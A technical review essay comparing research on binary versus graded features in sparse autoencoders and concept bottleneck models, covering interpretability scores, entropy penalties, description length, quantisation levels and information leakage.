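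The weighted average is also much less reliable when it comes from a small sample. Suppose 32 of 32,000 features are active on each token, so the average feature fires on 0.1% of tokens. A feature that fires on half of all tokens accounts for only 1.6% of the layer's activations. But in a sample of 100 features, it has about five times the weight of the other 99 combined. If those 99 score 0.9 and the frequent one scores 0.6, the plain average is 0.90 and the weighted average is 0.65. Quirke and colleagues seem to have averaged over sampled features, so their weighted scores may depend heavily on which features were sampled. Using three training runs for each setting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

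The larger model gave a different result.

| Score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

On the larger model, binary features score higher than continuous ones on every measure, including the weighted ones. This was a single training run, and it used a different optimiser from the small model's transcoders, so model size may not explain why the two models' results differ. The continuous scores are also strangely low. Half the test examples are positive, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score an F1 of 0.67, about the same as three of the four continuous scores. Still, this is the only result on a larger model, and it contradicts the main reason for rejecting binary features.

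### Other tests of the top-k version

Sparse probing tests whether a classifier that can use only a few features can detect a given concept. In Quirke and colleagues' figures, binary transcoders scored higher than continuous ones at three of four layers before fine-tuning, although the researchers write that the binary ones did worse until both were fine-tuned. At layer 9, the binary transcoder scored 66.9 and the continuous one 60.3. Binary features were behind only at the first layer, with 64.5 against 69.4, and the Gumbel version made up that difference. The concepts in these tests are either present or absent, which may favour binary features.

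The unreadable features also contribute to the model's performance. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score and divided them into groups with the same total number of activations. Removing either of two groups with very high scores hurt performance most. Removing any one of the other groups did about the same amount of damage as removing another, so a poorly understood feature seems to matter as much per activation as a moderately well understood one.

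Even a perfect score can be misleading. One binary feature, described as responding to verbs of searching, scored perfectly in both tests. It responds to "search", "looking" and "quest", but in the example passages it sometimes stays off when "search" appears. This didn't lower its scores because the negative examples were random passages, few of which would mention searching. Choosing negative examples that resemble the positive ones would make the tests harder.

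Quirke and colleagues conclude that they "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes". They tried to remove the unreadable weak activations, but they think the same polysemanticity reappeared as features that fire too often.

### Penalising entropy across a batch

Cho and colleagues use neither top-k nor a limit on how many features one input can activate. For an activation vector $h_0$, their autoencoder computes

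$$h_B=\Gamma(h_0W_{\text{in}}),\qquad \hat h_0=h_BW_{\text{out}}+b,$$

where $\Gamma$ outputs 1 for numbers that are zero or more and 0 for negative ones. The encoder has no offset, so doubling $h_0$ never changes the code. Cho and colleagues suggest that binary features can separate concepts that share a direction but lie at different distances from the origin. The encoder in their formula can't do this.

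The reconstruction loss for a batch of $n_b=512$ vectors is

$$\mathcal L_r=\frac1{n_b}\sum_{h_0}\lVert h_0-\hat h_0\rVert_2 ,$$

and the other loss term is

$$\mathcal L_e=\alpha_e\,\mathbf H\!\left[\frac1{n_b}\sum_{h_0}h_B\right]+\alpha_c\sum_{i\ne j}\big|\mathrm{cov}(h_B)_{ij}\big|,\qquad \mathbf H[p]=-\sum_i p_i\log_2p_i .$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the batch on which feature $i$ is on. The entropy term is meant to make features rare, and the covariance term discourages features from varying together. Both terms have a weight of $10^{-7}$, and the entropy term is not applied during the first quarter of training.

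The formula for $\mathbf H$ is only half the entropy of a binary variable, which is

$$-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For rare features, the printed formula is close to the entropy. A feature that is on 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and the formula gives 0.07. For a feature that is on half the time, the entropy is 1 bit, but the formula gives 0.5. The formula is largest at $p=1/e\approx37\%$ instead of 50%, so a feature that is on 40% of the time could lower the penalty by firing more often.

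However, Cho and colleagues' code probably uses the full formula. They tested the autoencoder's information estimates on artificial vectors, each the sum of a random subset of $r$ perpendicular directions. Such data contain $r$ bits, and the estimates matched $r$. With the printed formula, a layer with one feature for each direction would have given an estimate of only $r/2$ bits.

Top-k does not penalise a feature that fires on half of all tokens, as long as it is among the $k$ largest each time, but the entropy penalty for such a feature is close to the maximum. Cho and colleagues plotted how often each feature was active and found no very frequent ones, whereas ordinary SAEs had some. Frequent binary features may therefore be a side effect of the top-k rule rather than of binarisation.

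### Burstiness and the count of interpretable features

A binary feature has no strength, but Cho and colleagues' scoring method needs to know which features are most active on a token. They rank features by burstiness, defined as

$$\beta=\log_2|h-\bar h| ,$$

where $h$ is the feature's value (0 or 1) and $\bar h$ is its average over all the test inputs. The probability of the observed value is $1-|h-\bar h|$, so a higher burstiness means a more surprising value. A feature that is usually off ($\bar h=0.01$) scores −0.01 when it is on and −6.6 when it is off. One that is on half the time always scores −1. A feature that is nearly always on counts as active when it switches off.

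A feature counts as active on a token if its activation is among the ten highest for that token. A language model receives five tokens on which the feature is active, each in context, and names what they have in common. It then judges whether the name fits each of up to eight further tokens. The share of "yes" answers is the feature's score, and any feature with a score above zero counts as interpretable.

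This test is easy to pass. It uses only tokens on which the feature is active, so a vague name isn't penalised for fitting other tokens as well. A single "yes" is also enough for a feature to count as interpretable. If a name fits 10% of tokens by chance, a feature tested on eight of them has a 57% chance of passing.

The table compares the binary autoencoder with the strongest general competitor, a top-k SAE, on Llama 3.2-1B and 3B. The judge is GPT-4.1-mini. "Total" is the sum of the features' scores, calculated from the mean score and the number of active features.

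| Layer | Top-k: interpretable | Mean score | Total | Binary: interpretable | Mean score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1B) | 2,614 | 0.439 | 1,550 | 2,249 | 0.422 | 1,270 |
| 9 (1B) | 2,389 | 0.450 | 1,430 | 3,370 | 0.370 | 1,730 |
| 11 (1B) | 2,540 | 0.440 | 1,500 | 3,882 | 0.360 | 1,970 |
| 14 (1B) | 1,900 | 0.389 | 1,050 | 3,963 | 0.324 | 1,980 |
| 20 (3B) | 2,286 | 0.402 | 1,300 | 5,956 | 0.308 | 2,870 |

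The claim that the binary bottleneck finds the largest number of interpretable features holds at four of the five layers, but at layer 5 the top-k SAE finds more. The binary features have a lower mean score at every layer. At layer 11, the binary bottleneck finds 53% more interpretable features, but the total score is only 31% higher because many of the extra features score just above the threshold for counting as interpretable.

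Cho and colleagues attribute the binary autoencoder's low mean to features too complex for the judge to describe, and add that it scores higher than the top-k SAE once its low-scoring features are left out. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the binary autoencoder's best 3,500 features at layer 11 average 0.574, compared with 0.452 for the whole top-k SAE. But they removed no features from the top-k SAE. Dropping only its zero-scoring features would raise its average to 0.575 and leave 2,684 features. The binary autoencoder would still have about 30% more features at the same average, which is an advantage by this measure but a smaller one than their comparison suggests.

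Most of the other baselines are weak. The "gated SAE" is a ReLU with a fixed cutoff of 0.5. It lacks the two encoder paths that define the published method, and it had only 17 active features at layer 5. The scoring may also favour the binary autoencoder over the top-k SAE. Burstiness adjusts for how often each binary feature fires, but the top-k features are ranked for the ten places by raw strength, so a few with large values can fill many of them.

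The binary version didn't reconstruct activations as well either. Cho and colleagues see no significant difference in reconstruction error, but the binary autoencoder's error was 25% to 100% higher than the top-k SAE's at all five layers. A variant that combines several bits into one number reduces the error. The binary version's higher error agrees with Quirke and colleagues' result, so the two studies conflict less on reconstruction than they appear to.

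### Why the verdicts differ

| | Quirke and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on activity | $k$ features per token | entropy of each feature over a batch |
| A feature counts as active when | its value is 1 | its value is among the ten most surprising |
| Test examples | half active, half inactive | active only |
| Headline measure | average score | number of features scoring above zero |
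| Main comparison | the same design with graded features | SAEs with other sparsity rules |

The comparison in the left-hand column isolates binarisation better, because little else changes. The right-hand comparison also adds a new sparsity penalty, so we can't tell which change produced the extra features. The right-hand comparison's scoring would also tend to miss the problem that Quirke and colleagues found. A feature that is on half the time has a burstiness of −1 on every token and will rarely be in the top ten, so any unreadable information it carried would hardly affect the results.

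Both studies also depend on a language model to describe the features. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that scores based on such descriptions mix up how interpretable a feature is with how good its explanation is. For example, the tokens for one of Cho and colleagues' features all end in "em", but many come from the word "trembled", so the judge named the feature after trembling and shaking. It scored zero, although a person could state its rule in a few words.

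Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, raise a more serious doubt about automated explanation scores. They argue that an SAE with both fewer active features and lower error than another probably does so by combining concepts, so a good measure should not rate it as less polysemantic. For top-k SAEs on a Gemma language model, the scores rated it as less polysemantic in 89% of such pairs, compared with 50% for a random measure. However, their theorem concerns the best possible SAE at each level of sparsity and error, so exceptions among trained SAEs don't prove that the measure is wrong.

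### Is polysemanticity impossible to remove?

Quirke and colleagues suspect that polysemanticity is "ineliminable", meaning that removing it in one place makes it appear in another, but they say they can't prove it. If they are right, no method could fully break down a network's activations into interpretable features. They connect this to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that the mind isn't built from separate logical atoms.

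The experiment doesn't establish that the information in weak activations moved into frequent features, because nobody traced it from one to the other. Frequent features could have a simpler cause. Suppose the activations vary along some direction, following a bell curve, and a single on-or-off feature has to represent that variation. The squared error is lowest if the feature splits the tokens in half at the average, which accounts for $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance. The feature then fires on half of all tokens, those on one side of the average. A person might struggle to describe it from examples even if the direction has one clear role.

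Some evidence suggests that frequent features can have clear roles. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied frequently active features in ordinary SAEs. These often came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, with each pair reconstructing one direction in the residual stream. When they removed these directions and retrained the SAE, fewer new frequent features appeared, so the features seem to come more from the language model than from SAE training. Many had identifiable functions, from tracking text structure in early layers to affecting the model's output in the last ones. However, these features were continuous, and the continuous transcoders in Quirke and colleagues' experiment had no features nearly as frequent as those in the binary transcoders.

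Mencattini and colleagues offer a better theoretical argument for the suspicion. In their model, each input is a sum of perpendicular vectors, one for each concept present, and concepts are simply present or absent. Suppose every feature represents a single concept. Each concept in an input is then either represented, which adds one active feature, or missed, which adds one to the squared error. With $R$ for the average number of active features, $D$ for the average error and $\lVert c\rVert_0$ for the number of concepts present,

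$$R+D=\mathbb E\,\lVert c\rVert_0 .$$

A feature that combines concepts can give a lower error than one that represents a single concept. Suppose A and B occur together in 20% of inputs and each occurs without the other in 5%, while a third concept, C, is common enough to need its own feature. If only two features are available, using them for B and C misses A in 25% of inputs. Using one for "A and B" and the other for C leaves an error in only the 10% of inputs where A or B occurs without the other. The combined feature gives a lower error whenever A and B occur together more often than either occurs without the other. In one simulation with four concepts and three features, training started from a nearly monosemantic layer and made it polysemantic because this reduced the error.

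Since the concepts in this model are already on or off, making the features binary does not relieve the pressure towards polysemanticity. That supports part of what Quirke and colleagues say. But polysemanticity disappears in the same model if each concept has its own feature and there is no cap on how many features can be active. Reconstruction is then perfect, and every feature has a single meaning. Each input has a longer list of active features as a result, except for some data, such as when the concepts never occur together.

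*Complete or Sparse* (2026) similarly concludes that if concepts are sparse and never negative, and the layer has enough neurons for all of them, then a code with selective neurons is also the most efficient one. If the layer is too narrow, recovering the concepts generally fails. Layers in real networks may well be too narrow, and nobody knows how many concepts they use, so this doesn't prove that a readable code is achievable. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts remained spread over several neurons in their sparse-weight models. They suggest that a little superposition may always be an advantage, or that their layers, which are thousands of neurons wide, would need to be closer in width to the millions of features in a typical SAE.

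Removing polysemanticity therefore seems possible, but it may require a much wider layer because, as Quirke and colleagues acknowledge, each binary feature can express less. They also acknowledge that some of their models had many dead features, which leave less of the layer's width in use.

### Controlling how often features fire

Designers can also rule out very frequent features directly. Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, compress embeddings, the vectors that represent whole documents, into a few binary features. If $\bar p_j$ is feature $j$'s average probability of being on across a batch, their balance penalty for $K$ features with a target of $A$ active ones is

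$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big(\bar p_j-\frac AK\Big)^2 .$$

A separate term pushes each feature's probability of being on towards 0 or 1 for each document. This is nearly the reverse of Cho and colleagues' penalty, which makes each feature's average rate extreme. With 16 features and a target of six active per document, each feature was on for between 34% and 40% of 127,600 news items, close to the 37.5% implied by the target.

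Making features fire equally often doesn't make them meaningful, and Iacus and Qi say that their penalties don't guarantee interpretability. They work out what a feature or combination of features means afterwards, by reading the documents it selects. The news items produced 12,174 different combinations, which can change when training starts from different random weights. Concepts also differ greatly in how common they are, so requiring every feature to fire equally often will split some concepts and merge others. Limiting only very frequent features would be less harmful, but Quirke and colleagues mention that earlier researchers tried such penalties on SAEs and didn't find them especially promising.

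They suggest mixing binary and continuous features, because some concepts are a matter of degree. For example, one feature in Gao and colleagues' model tracks list nesting by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text, and a later attention head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. They could predict the mistake only because they understood what the feature's strength meant, and an on-or-off version would have hidden the cause.

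## How many levels does a feature need, and can information still hide in it?

Some features, such as the one for list nesting, need more than two levels. But every extra level is another value for a reader to interpret, and it gives the network more room to pass on information nobody intended.

### The capacity of a discrete layer

A feature with $L$ levels can carry at most $\log_2 L$ bits, so $d$ such features can carry at most $d\log_2 L$. For 512 features with 16 levels, that is 2,048 bits. If exactly $k$ of $n$ on-or-off features are active, the limit is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. In Tamkin and colleagues' attention codebooks, 8 of 10,000 codes are active per head, which gives

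$$\log_2\binom{10{,}000}{8}\approx 91\ \text{bits}.$$

Each head outputs 64 numbers, which could carry 256 bits at 4 bits each, so the codebook is a much tighter bottleneck. But the codes can still hold a lot of information for a reader to interpret. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes less than 16 bits, so the codes from a single head could in principle fully specify five tokens.

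If each active feature can also take any of $L-1$ non-zero levels, the capacity rises by $k\log_2(L-1)$ bits. With 16 levels, eight active features add 31 bits, for a total of 122. Three quarters of the capacity therefore comes from which features are active, and rounding their strengths more coarsely doesn't reduce that share.

Capacity is only an upper limit, and real layers use much less. Cho and colleagues, in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, estimated the information in a language model's activations by adding up the entropies of their on-or-off features. For activations of 2,048 numbers, the estimate stayed below 700 bits, while an autoencoder of their default size could carry 8,192 bits, one per feature. The true figure is probably lower, because the sum counts information twice when features overlap.

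### Hiding a message in on-or-off features

A small number of levels limits what each feature can carry but not what combinations of features can. Suppose a "red crown" feature is on for half of all birds, regardless of sex. A second feature copies it for males and reverses it for females. Neither feature alone gives any information about a bird's sex, but the two agree exactly when the bird is male. If $s$ is the sex and both sexes are equally common,

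$$I(s;z_1)=I(s;z_2)=0,\qquad I(s;z_1,z_2)=1\ \text{bit}.$$

A reader would notice that the second feature has no clear meaning, but a method from coding theory avoids leaving this clue. Three on-or-off features are numbered 01, 10 and 11 in binary. The message is the exclusive-or of the active features' numbers, which has a 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1. If 01 and 11 are active, the message is 10. To send 11 instead, the encoder switches off feature 01. It can send any of the four two-digit messages by changing at most one feature.

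With 255 features, the same trick can encode any of 256 messages, enough to identify each of the 200 species in the bird dataset. At most one feature would be wrong for each photograph, so all the features could match human labels almost perfectly while the layer's output also contained a hidden code for the species.

None of the experiments described here suggests that ordinary training finds such a code. A linear readout couldn't decode it, because exclusive-or isn't a weighted sum. An L1 penalty discourages it, since most features in a sparse layer are off and the encoder would usually have to turn an extra one on. But a later network $G$ with hidden layers could decode it, so other information could pass through even when the individual features are accurate.

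### Experiments with different numbers of levels

Cho and colleagues varied the number of levels with a method they call more-bit decoding. It groups every $C$ on-or-off units into one number before the decoder uses them:

$$h_R=\frac{1}{2^C-1}\sum_{j=0}^{C-1}2^j h_{B,j}.$$

For $C=4$, the bits $(1,0,1,1)$ combine into $(1+4+8)/15\approx0.87$. The entropy penalty still acts on the separate bits, but the researchers interpret the combined numbers. The table gives their results for layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, with the interpretable share calculated from their counts.

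| Bits per feature | Levels | Reconstruction loss | Active features | Interpretable features | Interpretable share | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 3,882 | 71% | 0.360 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 2,951 | 70% | 0.371 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 2,170 | 72% | 0.391 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 2,029 | 71% | 0.376 |

Three quarters of the improvement in reconstruction comes from going from two levels to four. The number of interpretable features falls by almost half between one bit and four, but so does the number of active features, and the share that is interpretable hardly changes. By this measure, a feature with 16 levels is about as easy to name as one with two. (Naming a feature is easier than explaining all its levels, which the test doesn't require.)

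Cho and colleagues suggest that a binary layer splits a continuous attribute into several features, and that decoding with more bits merges them again. This fits the falling counts, but they don't trace any particular attribute to check it. Using more bits per feature also makes the encoder larger, because the number of combined features stays fixed, so some of the improvement in reconstruction may come from the extra parameters. They describe the result as still better than the SAE baseline, which is true of the ordinary ReLU SAE, but the top-k SAE found more interpretable features in this layer than the three-bit and four-bit versions did.

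Work on speech also found that extra levels soon stop helping. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (Dieleman, Nash and colleagues, 2021) trained an autoencoder that turns a recording into four channels of rounded numbers. A penalty on changes keeps each channel constant for long stretches. With plain rounding, values near a threshold flickered between levels, so the quantiser changes level only when the value has moved more than a full step from the current level. This would make the sequence easier for a person to read.

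Dieleman and colleagues held the average rate at 75 changes per second and measured how well a speech recogniser could identify the sounds in the reconstructed audio. Using 21 levels gave no clear benefit over 15, and on visual inspection, codes with many levels or channels used their capacity less efficiently. The test used only 16 short recordings, and the researchers warn that its scores didn't always match what they heard. The test measured whether speech was intelligible, and they acknowledge that individual changes in the code may have no clear meaning.

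In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) rounded the activations of the image network DINOv3 more and more coarsely and gave them to simple classifiers whose weights stayed fixed. They measured the loss by $R^2$, the share of the activations' variance that survives rounding. Image classification and segmentation (labelling the parts of an image) were almost unaffected until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

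The formula for rounding error, $\Delta^2/12$, gives a rough estimate of how many levels this implies. If a coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, an $R^2$ of 0.8 corresponds to a step $\Delta$ of about $1.55\sigma$, and three levels then cover 98% of the values. An $R^2$ of 0.9 corresponds to a step of about $1.1\sigma$, and five levels cover 99%. So few levels can be enough because the classifiers combine many coordinates, whose rounding errors partly cancel. A network that depends on the exact value of one feature would tolerate less rounding error.

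Some concepts don't fit on a single scale, however many levels it has. Orientation, for example, is circular, so a single number would need a break where 359° meets 0°. On-or-off features can represent it only by dividing the circle into segments, such as 12 features for 30° each. A reader could easily understand these features but might not realise that they belong together. In the image network InceptionV1, individual neurons and SAE features each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues replaced single features with blocks of several numbers that become active together, and one block covered every orientation.

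### Replacing each feature with two values

Gao and colleagues tested whether the features in their sparse-weight language models need more than two values. For each of 20 small Python tasks, such as choosing the right closing bracket, they first removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. They then allowed each remaining node (a single neuron or a single channel of attention or the residual stream) only two values, a lower one $\ell$ and a higher one $r$. They replaced each original value with the nearer of the two and measured the task loss again. The values $\ell$ and $r$ are fitted separately for each node, so "off" need not mean zero. To choose starting values, they split the node's observed range at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, took the average value on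 each side of each split, and kept the pair that harmed the task least. Training then began with the identity function and gradually changed it into a step between the two values.

Many tasks still worked after this, although the results were noisy. Larger models tended to do better with the same number of non-zero weights. Allowing more non-zero weights also helped, which is surprising because it makes the circuits larger, and so less interpretable by Gao and colleagues' main measure. Their two signs of a readable model can conflict. Perhaps a model with more connections can give separate cases their own nodes instead of encoding them in how strongly one node activates, but the experiment doesn't show this.

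The test is lenient in that every task has only two possible answers, so two values may be enough for a node that would need more on ordinary text. This makes the exceptions more informative. One is the node with three values for list nesting. Others are attention channels that grow steadily through the text so that the model pays more attention to recent tokens. With two values, such a channel could only distinguish early tokens from late ones. But it is easy to understand as a continuous quantity, so a feature that needs many levels isn't always hard to read.

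### Description length

Comparing a layer that has many on-or-off features with one that has fewer graded ones requires a common unit. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose bits. Suppose someone wants to send a network's activations to a friend who has the SAE's decoder. The description length is the number of bits in the message, and the best SAE is the one with the shortest message whose error stays within a set tolerance. The decoder also has to be sent, but only once, so its cost per activation is negligible for a large dataset. If $L_0$ of $D$ features are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the description length is at most about

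$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D).$$

For an SAE trained on GPT-2 with 65 of 25,000 features active, identifying the active features and sending their strengths at 7 bits each takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original numbers at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits.

Their third example is a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is active at a time. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they multiplied $B$ by $\log_2 D$ instead of adding them. The formula gives $7+1{,}999=2{,}006$ bits. The SAE still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin, and its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance while the alternatives lose none.

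The same bit count can show when on-or-off features are worth using. Because order doesn't matter, naming the 65 active features out of 25,000 takes only about 647 bits, and their strengths add 455. Without strengths, that total could name about 120 active features, so a binary SAE would give a shorter description if it reached the same error with fewer than 120. Quirke and colleagues compared binary and graded features with equal numbers active, which gave the graded features many more bits to use. But bits don't measure a reader's effort directly, and looking up 120 features may well take longer than looking up 65 and their strengths.

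### Choosing the precision

To set $B$, Ayonrinde and colleagues round the features more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance. For images of handwritten digits, about 5 bits per non-zero value were enough. At that precision, rounding changed the squared error by about 0.0001, compared with a tolerance of 0.0150. They then count how often each feature $i$ takes each rounded value $\alpha$ and add up the entropies,

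$$H=-\sum_{i,\alpha}p^i_\alpha\log_2 p^i_\alpha .$$

By this measure, extra levels add few bits when a feature is rare. A feature that is on for 1% of inputs needs 0.08 bits per input if it has only one non-zero level. With 32 equally common non-zero levels, it needs another $0.01\times5=0.05$ bits.

Every feature has the same precision. The entropy already accounts for a feature that naturally takes only two values, since such a feature never uses more than 1 bit. Equal steps are also close to the best choice for minimising squared error if the decoder's vectors are orthogonal and have equal length. Halving a feature's step adds 1 bit each time the feature is active and reduces the squared error on that input by $\Delta^2/12-\Delta^2/48=\Delta^2/16$. This trade-off is the same for every feature, so there is no reason to give one a finer step than another.

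The argument fails if the aim is to preserve what the network does, because the network may depend on one feature's exact strength but only on whether another is active. One could then remove bits one at a time, always from the feature where this harms the network least. A reader could learn something about how the network uses each feature from the number of levels that feature has left.

### What description length favours

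Description length is better than an L1 or L0 penalty at discouraging unhelpful features that each represent a combination of traits. In the earlier example of red crowns and hooked beaks, a sparsity penalty slightly favours a separate feature for each combination over one feature per trait. Description length favours one feature per trait, because those features have a total entropy of 0.938 bits, compared with 0.954 for the combinations. But if the traits are strongly correlated, description length also favours the combinations. For example, when two traits occur together in 20% of inputs and each occurs alone in 5%, features for the combinations take 1.29 bits and features for the individual traits take 1.62.

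On the handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with different widths but the same error. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had features resembling whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments. The strokes do look like the most useful parts, but the researchers judged this by eye from samples, and they had to train many SAEs to find the best one.

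They also require "independent additivity", meaning that the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. They say a linear decoder satisfies this automatically. That is true of the reconstructed activations, but not of what later layers do with them. In the example of the red crown and the bird's sex, the decoder could add one vector for each feature, and a later layer could still detect whether the two features agree. A description length computed one feature at a time would not reveal this.

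Fel and colleagues use description length to compare blocks with single features. They take the tolerance from their rounding test, so the code only has to preserve what the tasks need. Naming 8 active blocks out of 10,000 takes 91 bits. If each block has three numbers, naming the same 24 numbers individually out of 30,000 would take 278 bits. On DINOv3, blocks of two to four numbers gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had room for 16. For these concepts, a designer has to choose how many numbers to group together as well as how many levels to allow.

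### Leakage from graded concepts

Concept bottleneck models provide the clearest evidence that information can hide in a feature's strength. Their training data includes concept labels, so we can compare the information a feature carries with what it should carry. One network predicts the concepts, and a second uses those predictions to choose a class. In a soft model, the second network receives a probability for each concept, while in a hard model it receives only 0 or 1.

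*Leakage* is information about the class that the concepts themselves don't contain. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c),$$

where $y$ is the class, $\hat c$ the soft concepts and $c$ the hard ones. This is how much the exact probabilities reduce the uncertainty about the class for someone who already knows the 0s and 1s.

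In an extreme case from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using a dataset that contained neither. A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. Both concepts are false for every image, so the second network should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

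Information leaks because a probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even a small probability gives some information about the digit. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes this as projecting the images into a space with fewer dimensions, which preserves some of their structure. Mahinpei and colleagues finished training the concept network before they trained the second network, so the leak didn't come from training the concept network to help with the final task.

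Training both networks together can make leakage worse. In another test, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. With the true 0s and 1s for those two, the best possible AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) is 0.875. The soft model reached 0.999, so its concept values must also have carried information about the third number. Adding a spare feature for the missing concept didn't fix this, because the feature didn't reliably learn that concept. Removing correlations between concepts also failed in a separate test, since uncorrelated features can still share information.

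How much extra information a concept carries also depends on how strongly training enforces the concept labels. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a soft concept trained with a weak penalty for wrong concept values strongly predicted both the class and the other concept. With a penalty 100 times as large, its values still showed some extra structure, while a hard model's values stayed close to the true 0s and 1s except where its predictions were uncertain.

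### Whether hard concepts stop it

*Leakage and Interpretability* holds that hard models cannot leak "by definition", because they learn the concepts separately from the class and pass on only binary values. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, concluded that leakage may always be a problem. They divided the space of digit images with random, meaningless boundaries and recorded only which side of each boundary an image was on. Even a modest number of these bits captured more about the images than they expected.

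The disagreement is largely about what counts as leakage. If $c$ in the formula above is the model's own rounded output, a hard model has zero leakage because $\hat c=c$. If $c$ is the true concept label, a hard model can still leak through its mistakes. For example, if it wrongly predicts a red crown for one species with an orange crown, that error helps identify the species. A bottleneck like Ali and colleagues' is more prone to this leakage than a standard hard concept model, because its encoder is trained on the class labels, which rewards any error that reveals the class.

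*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests leakage by shuffling the concept labels before training, so that a model without leakage should do no better than chance. Hard models stayed at or near chance. A stochastic model that represents dependencies between concepts reached 5% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. A "label-free" model with continuous concept scores was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with correct ones, so its accuracy hardly depended on the concepts being right. Setting the concepts to their correct values also sharply lowered this model's accuracy but raised that of the others. This makes sense if the exact scores carried information that the correction erased.

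However, the test is probably too easy for hard models. With shuffled labels, the concept network has little to learn, so its probabilities may stay close to each concept's average frequency. Rounding them would then give nearly the same 0s and 1s for every image, leaving almost no information to leak. A hard model that had learned its concepts well but made a few systematic mistakes could behave differently.

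### The cost in accuracy

Blocking leakage lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. A classifier that sees only correct 0s and 1s can't be more accurate than

$$\sum_c P(c)\max_y P(y\mid c),$$

because it has to give the same answer to every image with the same concepts. If 200 equally common species have only 150 different concept profiles, and all birds of a species share one profile, the limit is 75%. A soft model can exceed it by leaking.

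*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues for this reason that some leakage is benign. On the bird dataset, models trained in ways that limit leakage lost more accuracy than others when concepts were missing. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody knows every relevant concept in advance. The paper proposes training models to perform well when a person supplies the correct concepts, so that leaked information improves predictions without making corrections unreliable.

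This is a good argument for leaky models where accuracy matters most and people mainly want to correct mistakes, but it is less convincing as a defence of their interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that even without leakage, a model's concepts can't fully explain its predictions if some are missing. But when a hard model can't tell two species apart, a reader can see from their identical concepts that one is missing. A leaky model may give the right answer for a reason that isn't in its list of concepts.

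This method can't measure leakage in a bottleneck trained without concept labels, because there is no true $c$ to compare with. A partial substitute is to swap the codes of two images that a reader would describe identically from their active features, and check whether $G$'s prediction changes. If it does, the reader's description omits something the network uses.
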